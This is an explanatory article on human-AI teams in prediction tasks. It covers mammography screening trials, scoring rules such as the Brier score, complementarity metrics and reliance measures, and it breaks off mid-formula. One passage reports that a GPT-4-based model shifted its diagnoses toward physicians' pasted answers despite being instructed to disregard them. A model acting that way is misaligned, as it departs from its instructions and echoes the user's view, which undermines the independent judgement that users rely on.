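# Human-AI teams in prediction tasks and how to measure the quality of their collaboration

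## Hybrid prediction systems and how their predictions are scored

A human-AI team is any arrangement in which a human prediction and an AI prediction both influence one final prediction. Such teams read medical scans, forecast political events and estimate who will reoffend after release from prison. Researchers who study them mostly want to know whether the team predicts better than either the person or the AI would alone. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) calls this result complementarity. To test for it, researchers need to know what each member would have predicted separately, and they need a score that suits the task.

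In Germany's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to read with an AI-supported viewer. A radiologist using the viewer first reaches her own verdict. If she finds nothing suspicious but the software has rated the scan highly suspicious, the viewer shows an alert and marks the suspect region, and she either changes her verdict or keeps it. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times. They changed their verdict 1,077 times, and 204 of those reassessments led to a diagnosis of breast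 cancer. They kept their verdict the other 1,156 times, but nobody could yet say how often they were right, because a missed cancer may take two or three years to be detected.

### Prediction tasks and Meehl's comparison

In a prediction task, the predictor estimates an unknown outcome, and someone can later check the prediction against it. The outcome may be a future event, such as a prisoner's next offence, or something that already exists but is hidden, such as a tumour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) contrasts fields such as medicine and programming, where people can verify an answer, with life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments, which have no clear benchmark. People can rely too much on a chatbot in both cases, but researchers can count the errors only when the answers are verifiable.

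The psychologist Paul Meehl used a narrower definition in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. According to a later review of his work, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), Meehl made the contest between expert judgment and formulas central to applied psychology. He compared clinicians' informal judgment with actuarial rules, which turn the rates of past outcomes into predictions. In Recht's reconstruction of the comparison in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), Meehl included only questions with a short list of possible outcomes, gave both sides the same data, and judged them by their average success over many cases.

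The formulas usually predicted as well as people did, or better. One of Meehl's early examples was a parole study from the 1920s in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each prisoner one point for each of 21 favourable factors. Only one of the 68 men with 16 points or more committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Recht also reports a pooled analysis from 2000 that covered 136 predictions. Mechanical rules were ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were roughly level in 48%, and clinicians were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%.

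Recht argues that Meehl's terms almost guarantee this result. If 70 of 100 patients with identical records will relapse, someone who predicts relapse for all 100 will be right 70 times, and nobody working from the same records can expect to do better. A clinician who predicts relapse for only 70 can't use the records to choose which 70, so she can expect to be right 58 times (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). As long as the future resembles the past, a rule fitted to past rates will be hard to beat on average.

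The argument depends on both sides having the same data, but in Meehl's best-known example one side knows more. An actuarial table puts the chance that a certain professor goes to the cinema on a Friday at 90%. This Friday he has a broken leg, which the table doesn't take into account. Anyone who knows about the injury will cut the estimate to nearly zero. Meehl accepted that clinicians can spot such exceptions, but he wanted these judgments counted and scored like any other prediction, since clinicians can also see exceptions where there are none.

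Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, state the broken-leg condition formally for a yes-or-no diagnosis. The condition requires two kinds of case to have a probability above zero: those where the disease is present and the human detects it but the AI misses it, and those where the disease is absent and the human rules it out but the AI raises a false alarm. If neither kind occurred, the human would never be right where the AI was wrong, and choosing between their answers could not improve on the AI's.

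### Three arrangements

Meehl compared people's predictions with those of formulas, whereas a team needs a way to turn two answers into one. Campagner and colleagues write H for the human's answer, A for the AI's, F for the final decision and X for the truth. An arrangement is then a procedure for producing F from H and A, and there are three main ones.

In the most common arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides, as with the German alert. The person therefore has to judge in each case whether the AI's advice is good.

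A fixed rule can also combine the human's and the AI's predictions. If a doctor puts the chance of a disease at 70% and a model puts it at 40%, a simple average gives 55%. For yes-or-no answers, Campagner and colleagues describe a sceptical rule, which declares the disease present only if both the human and the AI do, and an alert rule, which declares it present if either does. The sceptical rule produces fewer false alarms, while the alert rule misses fewer cases.

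Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a rule for combining human and AI judgments. A human and an AI judge each case separately, their shared answer stands if they agree, and a second human breaks the tie if they don't. Neither human sees the AI's answer before judging. On ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, this rule was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who received AI advice. The rule required a second human judgment in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues formed the teams afterwards by pairing judgments that people had already made, so the result does not show how people would behave as tie-breakers at work.

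The remaining possibility is deferral, in which a rule assigns each case to either the AI or the human to decide alone. Eisemann and colleagues simulated such a rule by calculating what would have happened if no radiologist had read the 56.7% of all scans that their software tagged as normal. The cancer detection rate in the AI group would have been 16.7% above the control group's, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read every scan, and the recall rate would have been 15% below the control group's. Radiologists actually did read the tagged scans, and they found 20 cancers among those in the AI group.

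### Human-first and AI-first advice

When the AI advises a person, the protocol can be human-first or AI-first. In a human-first protocol, the person commits to an answer, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. In an AI-first protocol, the person can see the AI's answer from the start.

The human-first order comes from experiments on advice between people. In 1995 the psychologists Sniezek and Buckley introduced the judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" makes an estimate, receives an advisor's estimate and may then revise. Human-AI researchers have adopted this design, with the AI as advisor. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then predicted again.

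Because the judge answers both before and after receiving advice, a researcher can calculate how much the advice changed her answer. For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice, (final − initial) / (advice − initial). If she starts at 40, is advised 60 and then answers 50, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets and 17,296 people. Judges moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

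An AI-first protocol yields no such figure, since there is no initial answer. For example, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, randomised 70 physicians to one order or the other as they worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. Physicians in the human-first group scored 75% on their initial answers, using conventional reference sources, and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those in the AI-first group scored 85%. The researchers could compare the human-first group's answers to each case before and after the AI's analysis, and scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They could compare the AI-first group only with other physicians.

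A person's answer can also influence a conversational AI. In the human-first group, the physicians pasted their answers into the chat, and the model's analysis shifted towards them even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of human-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. Everett and colleagues took their AI-alone score from the AI-first group, where the model had answered before any physician did. That score averaged 87% (the 90% in their abstract matches the median, 89.5%). A human-first trial therefore records the person's independent answer, but it records the AI's independent answer only if the AI never sees the person's, as is normally the case with mammography software.

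Human-first designs can also reveal the AI's advice too early. In the German study, the "normal" tags were visible in the radiologists' worklist, so a radiologist who opened an untagged scan already knew that the software had not cleared it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) describes a protocol that hides the AI's output until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the evidence for it and a confidence level. The paper leaves open whether committing to an answer first protects people from bad advice or ties them more firmly to their own initial mistakes.

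### Scores for yes-or-no predictions

In Recht's general form of a score, a scoring function compares each prediction p with its outcome y, and the predictor's result is the average over all cases. Accuracy, the simplest example, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a mammography experiment in which a first reader, either a radiologist or an AI, marked suspicious areas. A radiologist, as second reader, then saw the marks and made the final decision. Four second readers each judged both breasts of 220 women, making 1,760 decisions, about half of them with the AI as first reader.

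| Final decision | Cancer present | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 323 | 256 |
| Not suspicious | 45 | 1,136 |

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct: (323 + 1,136) / 1,760 = 82.9%.
- Sensitivity is the share of actual cancers that the readers caught: 323 / (323 + 45) = 87.8%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy breasts that they cleared: 1,136 / (1,136 + 256) = 81.6%.

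Accuracy alone can mislead when the condition is rare. In the German programme, radiologists found cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women. Someone who labelled every scan normal would have been about 99.4% accurate but had a sensitivity of zero.

The share of "suspicious" decisions that are right, called the positive predictive value, also depends on how common cancer is. Sossavi and colleagues deliberately enriched their sample with cancers, and 323 of the 579 "suspicious" decisions, or 56%, were right. If only 0.6% of the breasts had contained a cancer, as in ordinary screening, fewer than 3% of such decisions would have been right at the same sensitivity and specificity. A team's accuracy in an enriched laboratory sample is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in a clinic.

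Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other. Most AI models output a number, and someone must choose the threshold above which it counts as a positive. Sossavi and colleagues chose a threshold intended to match the AI's sensitivity to the radiologists' average. On its own, the AI then had a sensitivity of 83.6% and a specificity of 71.5%, compared with 84.3% and 84.5% for the radiologists. A stricter threshold would have narrowed the gap in specificity and widened the gap in sensitivity. The "better member" of a team, meaning whichever of the human and the AI scores higher alone, can therefore depend on the threshold and the choice of score.

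### Scores for probabilities and for pooled studies

Forecasters usually give probabilities, and one outcome can't show whether a 60% forecast was right. Calibration compares the stated probabilities with how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 20 events an 80% chance and 12 of them happen (60%), she was overconfident by 20 percentage points.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose it rains on 40% of days. One forecaster says 40% every day. Another says 70% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and it rains on 70% of the first group and 10% of the second. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

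The Brier score separates them. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. Forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for three events, of which only the first happened, score (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.137. Saying 50% every time always scores 0.25. In the rain example, the constant forecaster scores 0.24 and the discriminating one 0.15. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If an event fails to happen, a forecast of 90% adds 0.81 to the total before averaging, while a forecast of 60% adds 0.36. Exaggerating also worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes the chance is q but reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. Some studies add up the squared gaps for both "happens" and "does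 not happen", which doubles every score, so readers need to check which version each study uses before comparing results.

Studies of human-AI teams report accuracy, Brier scores, points on a grading scale and other measures. To pool them, reviewers convert each result into an effect size such as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within the groups), with a small correction for sample size. If 20 people with AI average 82 points, 20 without it average 76, and the standard deviation is 12, then g = (82 − 76) / 12 × 0.98 = 0.49, where 0.98 is the correction, 1 − 3 / (4 × 40 − 9). With a standard deviation of 24, the same six-point difference would give a g of about 0.25. A large g can therefore reflect a large benefit or a small spread of scores within the groups, and converting g back into numbers of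 patients or forecasts requires the original scale.

### Uncertain ground truth

All of these calculations treat the recorded outcome as the truth, but medical records of outcomes are often incomplete. Sossavi and colleagues counted a breast as cancerous if pathology confirmed cancer and as healthy if two years of follow-up were normal. Eisemann and colleagues required only 200 days of follow-up at minimum, which was long enough to complete the diagnosis of women whom radiologists had recalled but too short to reveal most of the cancers they had missed. Their recorded outcomes also depended on the predictions, because an alert could lead to tests if the radiologist accepted it but usually led to none if she rejected it.

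Detecting a cancer does not always help the patient. The German AI group had more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts (1.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 in the control group). Some of these growths would never have caused harm, but each one counts as a correct detection.

When no test can establish the correct answer, researchers rely on expert judgment. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing who or what had written them. Only the final diagnosis had a fixed answer key. The graders agreed closely (a correlation of 0.91), which makes the scores consistent but not necessarily correct. If an answer key is wrong on 4 of 100 cases, a flawless predictor scores 96%, while a predictor who makes only those four mistakes scores 100%. Physicians with the same training as the graders may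 share some of their mistakes, which would inflate the physicians' scores relative to an AI's.

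## Complementarity: doing better than both the human and the AI

A team can do better than the human alone and still do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same design for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's predictions, which was still worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the team did better than either the human or the AI alone.

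### Augmentation and complementarity

Let L_H, L_AI and L_team be the average errors, or losses, of the human alone, the AI alone and the team on the same cases. The loss can be the share of wrong answers, the Brier score or any other score for which lower is better.

- Augmentation: L_team < L_H
- Complementarity: L_team < min(L_H, L_AI)

Vaccaro and colleagues call complementarity "synergy". Campagner and colleagues break it into human augmentation (the team beats the human) and AI augmentation (the team beats the AI). A complementary team must achieve both.

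If the human is better than the AI, the two definitions coincide, because a team that beats the human also beats the AI. They differ when the AI is better. A study can then truthfully report that doctors made fewer mistakes with the software than without it, even though the software alone would have made fewer still. Readers can't detect this unless the study also gives the AI's own score, and Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) note in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* that many studies leave out this comparison. The distinction matters in practice because the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled showed augmentation on average but not complementarity.

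### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose a human and an AI each answer yes or no on the same 100 cases, without seeing each other's answers.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Human wrong | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The human scores 75 and the AI scores 80. Someone who always picked the right party when they disagreed would score 95.

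Suppose two teams work through these cases. In each team, the human sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. Both teams get the 60 easy cases right, and both fail on the 5 cases that the human and the AI each get wrong on their own.

| | Both right (60) | Only AI right (20) | Only human right (15) | Neither right (5) | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 60 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 83 |
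| Team B | 60 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 79 |

Team A achieves complementarity. Team B gets four more cases right than the human but one fewer than the AI, so it achieves only augmentation. The teams differ only on the 35 cases where the members disagree. Compared with the AI, Team A gains the 9 cases where it rightly sided with the human and loses the 6 where it wrongly sided with the human. Team B gains 8 and loses 9.

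Augmentation is easy to achieve here. Someone who settled all 35 disagreements by tossing a coin would expect to get 17.5 right and score 77.5, which beats the human alone. Following the AI every time gets 20 right, so a team must get at least 21 to beat the AI. Team A does, with 23, but Team B gets only 19.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the opportunity as the share of cases where only the human is right, and the risk as the share where only the AI is right. Perfect selection between their answers beats the better member by the smaller of these shares, which is 15 points in the example. The researchers measured both shares on 3,957 questions from tasks such as detecting deception or unsafe actions by AI systems. The most common answer among three human raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right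 65.3% of the time. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so perfect selection would have scored 78.0%. The researchers then tried many rules for choosing between the human and AI answers. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination of task and method, the average result was 0.3 points below the better member.

### Complementarity potential

Hemmer and colleagues measure how much room for improvement the better member leaves. Their complementarity potential is the better member's loss, since perfect decisions would have a loss of zero. In the example, the AI is the better member and makes 20 errors, so the potential is 20. It has two parts:

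- The inherent potential is the part that the team could realise by taking the other member's answer. Here it is 15.
- The collaborative potential is the part that would require an answer neither member gave. Here it is 5.

The benefits of collaboration are easiest to picture when there are more than two possible answers. For example, a radiologist may suspect a malignant tumour while the AI finds no tumour. If she looks at the region the AI relied on and combines what she sees with the patient's history, she may correctly conclude that the tumour is benign.

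The complementarity effect is the part of the potential that the team realises, calculated as the better member's loss minus the team's. Team A makes 17 errors, so its effect is 20 − 17 = 3, or 15% of the potential. Team B makes 21, so its effect is −1. Like the potential, the effect has an inherent part and a collaborative part. These are 9 and −6 for Team A, and 8 and −9 for Team B. The collaborative part can be negative because Hemmer and colleagues count it as a collaborative loss when the team spoils a right answer from the better member. A team that rescued six hard cases and spoiled six easy ones would have a collaborative effect of zero, so reporting the rescued and spoiled cases separately is more informative.

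A team has inherent potential only if its weaker member is sometimes more accurate than its stronger one. Hemmer and colleagues trace these differences in accuracy to two sources. The first is information asymmetry. For example, a radiologist can talk to the patient, and a driving assistant can use sensors that the driver can't. The second is capability asymmetry, where the members process the same information differently.

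They tested each source in an experiment. In the experiment on information, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw an AI's estimates and then gave final answers. The AI used each house's address, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have.

| | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone, average error | $251,282 | $200,510 |
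| AI alone, average error | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team, average error | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Share of inherent potential realised | 34% | 45% |

Only the teams with photographs beat the AI by a statistically significant margin. The photographs increased the potential, and people also used a larger share of it. A team can blend two price estimates for the same case, which *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) calls within-instance complementarity. It contrasts this with across-instance complementarity, where the human contributes on some cases and the AI on others.

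In the experiment on capability, 144 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories with help from one of two AI models. Both models misclassified 4 of the 15 test images, but Hemmer and colleagues had trained one of them, the complementary model, to do well on images that people find hard. Participants alone misclassified about 30% of the images. Teams with the ordinary model misclassified 24.7% and realised 58% of the inherent potential, while teams with the complementary model misclassified 14.6% and realised 89%.

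The choice of images favoured the complementary model. It made more errors than the ordinary model on the full test set (33.8% compared with 26.7%), but the researchers picked 15 images on which the two models were equally accurate. The result is good evidence that the pattern of an AI's errors matters when overall accuracy is equal. It does not show whether a better pattern makes up for a loss of seven percentage points in the AI's own accuracy.

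### The choice of baseline

The usual definition compares the team with whichever member is better over all the cases. In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) proposes a stricter comparison with the better answer on each case, which would be 95 in the example. A team that only picks among its members' answers can never beat this baseline, even if it always picks correctly. Ferrario considers both baselines legitimate but recommends the stricter one where individual errors matter, as in medical diagnosis. In practice, however, nobody can always pick the better answer, because that would require knowing the correct answers in advance. The 95 is therefore useful as a ceiling, but a hospital could actually get 80 by using the AI alone.

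**Average or best person.** Studies usually test many people, so they must decide whose score counts as the human's. Suppose the 75 in the example is the average for people whose scores range from 60 to 88 when they work alone. Team A's 83 then beats the average person but not the best one. The right choice depends on who would realistically do the work without the AI. A hospital that must divide its scans among all its radiologists should compare the team with the average radiologist. A firm that could send every question to its best forecaster should compare the team with her, provided it identified her from earlier questions. Shi and colleagues used the joint answer of three raters, which is usually harder to beat than a single rater's.

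Average scores can show complementarity even when no individual has achieved it. Suppose the AI scores 80, half of the people score 70 alone, and the other half score 90. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the average score with AI is 85. This is higher than both the AI's score and the people's average score alone, which are each 80, but no individual has beaten both the AI and their own score alone.

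*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a classroom experiment in which 69 participants managed stock in a simulated shop. Teams of a person and a language model scored an average of 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better baseline. In the "human alone" baseline, people had recommendations from a conventional stock-control formula. When the researchers instead compared each team with its person or the AI, whichever did better, the average gain was clearly positive in only one of three games.

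No participant played the same game both with and without the language model, so the researchers could not observe any individual's gain. They could still calculate a minimum share of people who gained. For example, if 70% of people would score 0.5 or less using the better of their own play and the AI's, but only 40% of teams do, then at least 30% of people must have gained from teamwork. The largest such gaps in the three games were 60, 30 and 36 percentage points. The two lower figures are less reliable than they look, because each group had only about 21 people per game, and the largest gap between two random samples of that size from the same population can average as much as 17 percentage points.

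The better member's score is an estimate, and taking the larger of two estimates tends to overestimate the true value. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) includes a short proof of this for sample averages. If the human and the AI are both truly right 80% of the time, and a study tests each on its own set of 100 cases, the higher score will average about 82.3%. A team that is truly right 82% of the time would then appear, on average, slightly worse than its better member. The bias is small when the test is large or one member is clearly better. A study can avoid it by using one set of cases to decide which member is better and another to measure that member. This can make the baseline too low if the study picks the wrong member, and *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) notes that no estimator is unbiased in every case.

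Some studies ignore the noise in the AI's score. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compares the results of eight or nine participants with a single fixed AI score. Hemmer and colleagues also treated the AI's score as fixed, although one more correct image out of 15 would have raised it by almost seven points. Such tests can show that similar people would beat the AI on the same cases, but not that they would beat it on new ones.

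*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalyses a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues with 1,621 participants, which originally found that teams beat their better member. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a random sample from a larger pool, this result still held for two tasks that involved classifying the sentiment of texts, but not for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

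Team A's margin would not be statistically significant in such a test either. The team corrected the AI's answer 9 times and made it wrong 6 times, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that favourable 30% of the time. At the same rates, a study would need about 640 cases for the margin to reach significance at the 5% level.

**An outdated AI.** Riedl and Weidmann also analyse 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time, and people working with GPT-4o did better than either. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models are much stronger. The result shows that people could add something to GPT-4o, but not that a team would beat the best AI available now. If a new model scored 90 on the 100 cases, Team A's 83 would no longer be a reason to keep the human involved. Only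 a new experiment could show what the human would score with the new model.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people who treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same evidence. In this model, if the AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, the AI alone eventually outperforms the team. A claim of complementarity should therefore include the AI version and the date of the test.

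If law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the AI alone is not a real alternative. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation, meaning that the team outperforms the human alone, as a useful measure in such settings. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) notes that many studies focus on AI-assisted people for these reasons. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), for example, participants marked faces in videos so that software could anonymise them. The researchers judged the stakes too high for the AI to work alone, so the only baseline they needed for their main comparison was the score of people without AI.

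By this standard Team B is worth having, since it gets 79 cases right and the human alone gets 75. The AI's own score is still worth reporting, because a legislator reviewing the requirement for a human decision would want to know that it results in one fewer correct case in 100.

The video researchers left time out of their test of complementarity because a human and an AI together will always take longer than the AI alone. If a team had to be both faster and more accurate than each member, almost no team would pass. But if researchers ignore time, a team that needs an hour to avoid one error counts the same as a team that needs a minute.

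### Complementarity as evidence of a reliable process

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) raises four objections to the usual definition, one of which is that it neglects cost. Another is that it has little theory behind it. A third is that researchers can establish complementarity only once they know the right answers, so it can't help a doctor decide whether to follow the AI on the next scan. The last is that the definition covers only relative accuracy. If the human is right on 40 cases in 100, the AI on 45 and the team on 50, the team is complementary but still wrong half the time. Good average accuracy can also hide high error rates for some groups of patients.

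To include cost, they define a net gain:

Net gain = Δ − λc

Here Δ is the better member's loss minus the team's loss, c is the amount of resources the teamwork uses, and λ is the smallest improvement per unit of resources that the institution will accept. Team A makes 3 fewer errors per 100 cases than the AI. Suppose its human spends one minute on each case, so c is 100 minutes, and the hospital wants at least one error avoided per hour of the human's time, so λ is 1/60. The net gain is 3 − 100/60 = 1.33, and the team is worthwhile. At two minutes per case, the net gain is 3 − 200/60 = −0.33. The hospital has to choose λ itself, and Ferrario and colleagues want institutions to publish the value and the reasons for it.

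More broadly, they propose treating complementarity as evidence of reliability rather than as the goal. They draw on reliabilism, a philosophical theory on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, a patient is justified in accepting a diagnosis from a doctor working with an AI if the doctor and the AI reach it through a reliable process. A record of complementarity is one sign that the process is reliable. Other signs include a well-chosen prediction target, validation on the right population, trained users, and checks after each software update.

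On this account, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If an AI never makes a mistake, no team can outperform it, but a person who always follows it is still part of a reliable process. Ferrario and colleagues also imagine a forensic examiner who compares voices with the help of well-tested software. She and the software usually agree, so the team only slightly outperforms its better member, and every extra round of checking delays a court case. The laboratory can still be highly reliable because of its peer review and its strict limits on when examiners may use the software.

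The objection that complementarity is a yes-or-no property was already partly out of date, because Δ is the same quantity as the complementarity effect that Hemmer and colleagues had published the year before. Complementarity can only be calculated afterwards, but the same is true of accuracy, as Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge. The objections about cost and absolute accuracy are stronger, and researchers can act on them by reporting the human's, the AI's and the team's scores together with the time taken.

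The claim that complementarity is evidence of reliability is harder to accept, because a patient's reason to trust a team's diagnoses depends on the team's own accuracy. Team A is right in 83 of 100 cases. If the AI alone scored 85 instead of 80, the team would no longer be complementary, but the patient would have just as much reason to trust it. The comparison with the AI matters to the hospital manager, who has to decide whether to use the team.

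In some teams, complementarity plausibly shows that the members correct each other's mistakes, which may help the process stay reliable in future. Ferrario and colleagues could give this reply, but the reanalysis by Riedl and Weidmann shows that it does not hold in general. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, teams beat both members on average, yet they did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The gains came almost entirely from people following the AI when it was right, so the result depended on how often the AI was right.

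The proposal also leaves open how to weigh the different kinds of evidence, and it uses thought experiments as illustrations. Its advice that regulators should not make complementarity a legal requirement is still sound. A hospital whose team scores 83 with an AI that scores 85 would fail such a requirement. It could pass by switching to an AI that scores 74, as long as the new team scored at least 76, but its patients would then receive more wrong diagnoses.

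## Over-reliance and under-reliance: counting when advice is followed

Teams A and B worked on the same 100 cases with the same AI. Only Team A beat the AI, because its human made better choices about when to follow the advice. Over-reliance means following advice that the human should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that the human should have followed. To distinguish either one from an ordinary mistake, researchers need to know what the human would have answered without the advice, and not every study records this.

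### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust him but still follow his advice because it is the best option she has, or trust him in general but reject one recommendation. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, in which participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". They measure reliance by comparing people's decisions with the advice.

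People's questionnaire scores are only loosely related to how often they follow an AI's recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation was r = 0.425, so the scores accounted for 18% of the variation in behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also follow advice for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or reducing their workload.

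*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews experiments that used people's behaviour to judge whether they relied on AI appropriately. It includes 22 studies from 729 search results. Twenty of them also used questionnaires or ratings, and the review lists trust questions in nine. Ten scored reliance in a way derived from research on "appropriate trust", a term that many earlier papers used interchangeably with appropriate reliance. The review can't show how often researchers substitute a trust score for behaviour, because it excluded studies without a behavioural measure. It also excluded studies that counted how often people followed advice but did not account for whether the advice was right.

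### Agreement rate, switch rate and weight of advice

Two simple measures of reliance are:

- Agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI's advice / all decisions
- Switch rate = decisions changed to match the AI's advice / decisions where the first answer differed from the advice

Eight of the 22 studies used the agreement rate and eight used the switch rate, often together.

Suppose Teams A and B used a human-first protocol, so each human's unaided answer was also her first answer. Team A's human initially agreed with the AI on 65 of the 100 cases, 60 where both were right and 5 where both were wrong. (With only two possible answers, two wrong answers must be the same.) She then switched to the AI's answer on 20 of the 35 disagreements. Her agreement rate is (65 + 20) / 100 = 85%, and her switch rate is 20/35 = 57%.

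Now add a Team C, whose human switches equally often but on different cases.

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (20 chances) | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Switched to wrong advice (15 chances) | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Agreement rate | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Switch rate | 57% | 51% | 57% |
| Team score | 83 | 79 | 71 |

Teams A and C have the same agreement and switch rates, but Team A beats the AI and Team C does worse than the human alone. With 20 switches in 35 disagreements, a team could score from 65 to 95, depending on which advice it followed.

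The weight of advice has the same problem with numerical estimates. The person who moved from 40 to 50 after advice of 60 has a weight of 0.5 whether the true value is 57, in which case the advice cut her error from 17 to 7, or 43, in which case it raised her error from 3 to 7. The weight is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. The appendix of the review by Raees and Papangelis prints the formula upside down, which would turn this 0.5 into 2.

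### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases where following the advice changes whether the answer is right. They record whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer are each right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. They then set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply kept her own view. The other four are:

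- The first answer is wrong, the advice is right, and the person follows it (correct AI reliance).
- The first answer is wrong, the advice is right, and the person keeps her answer (under-reliance).
- The first answer is right, the advice is wrong, and the person keeps her answer (correct self-reliance).
- The first answer is right, the advice is wrong, and the person follows it (over-reliance).

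Two ratios summarise these outcomes:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

In the example, there were 20 cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Team A corrected 14 of them, so its RAIR is 14/20 = 0.70, and Team B corrected 11, for an RAIR of 0.55. In another 15 cases, the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Team A kept 9 of its right answers, for an RSR of 0.60, and Team B kept 8, for an RSR of 0.53. Team A did better on both kinds of case, but the agreement rate and the switch rate could not show this.

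The ratios need to be read together because someone who follows the AI in every disagreement has a perfect RAIR of 1 but an RSR of 0, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. A person who switches at random in 30% of disagreements can expect an RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.70. For yes-or-no questions, the two ratios add up to about 1 for anyone who can't tell right advice from wrong, however often they follow it. The sum is 1.30 for Team A and 1.08 for Team B, so Team B's human was only slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to follow.

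The ratios also determine whether the team beats the AI. Write CA for the number of wrong first answers that met right advice (20 here) and IA for the number of right first answers that met wrong advice (15 here). Provided that nothing changes in the cases of first agreement:

Team's gain over the AI = RSR × IA − (1 − RAIR) × CA

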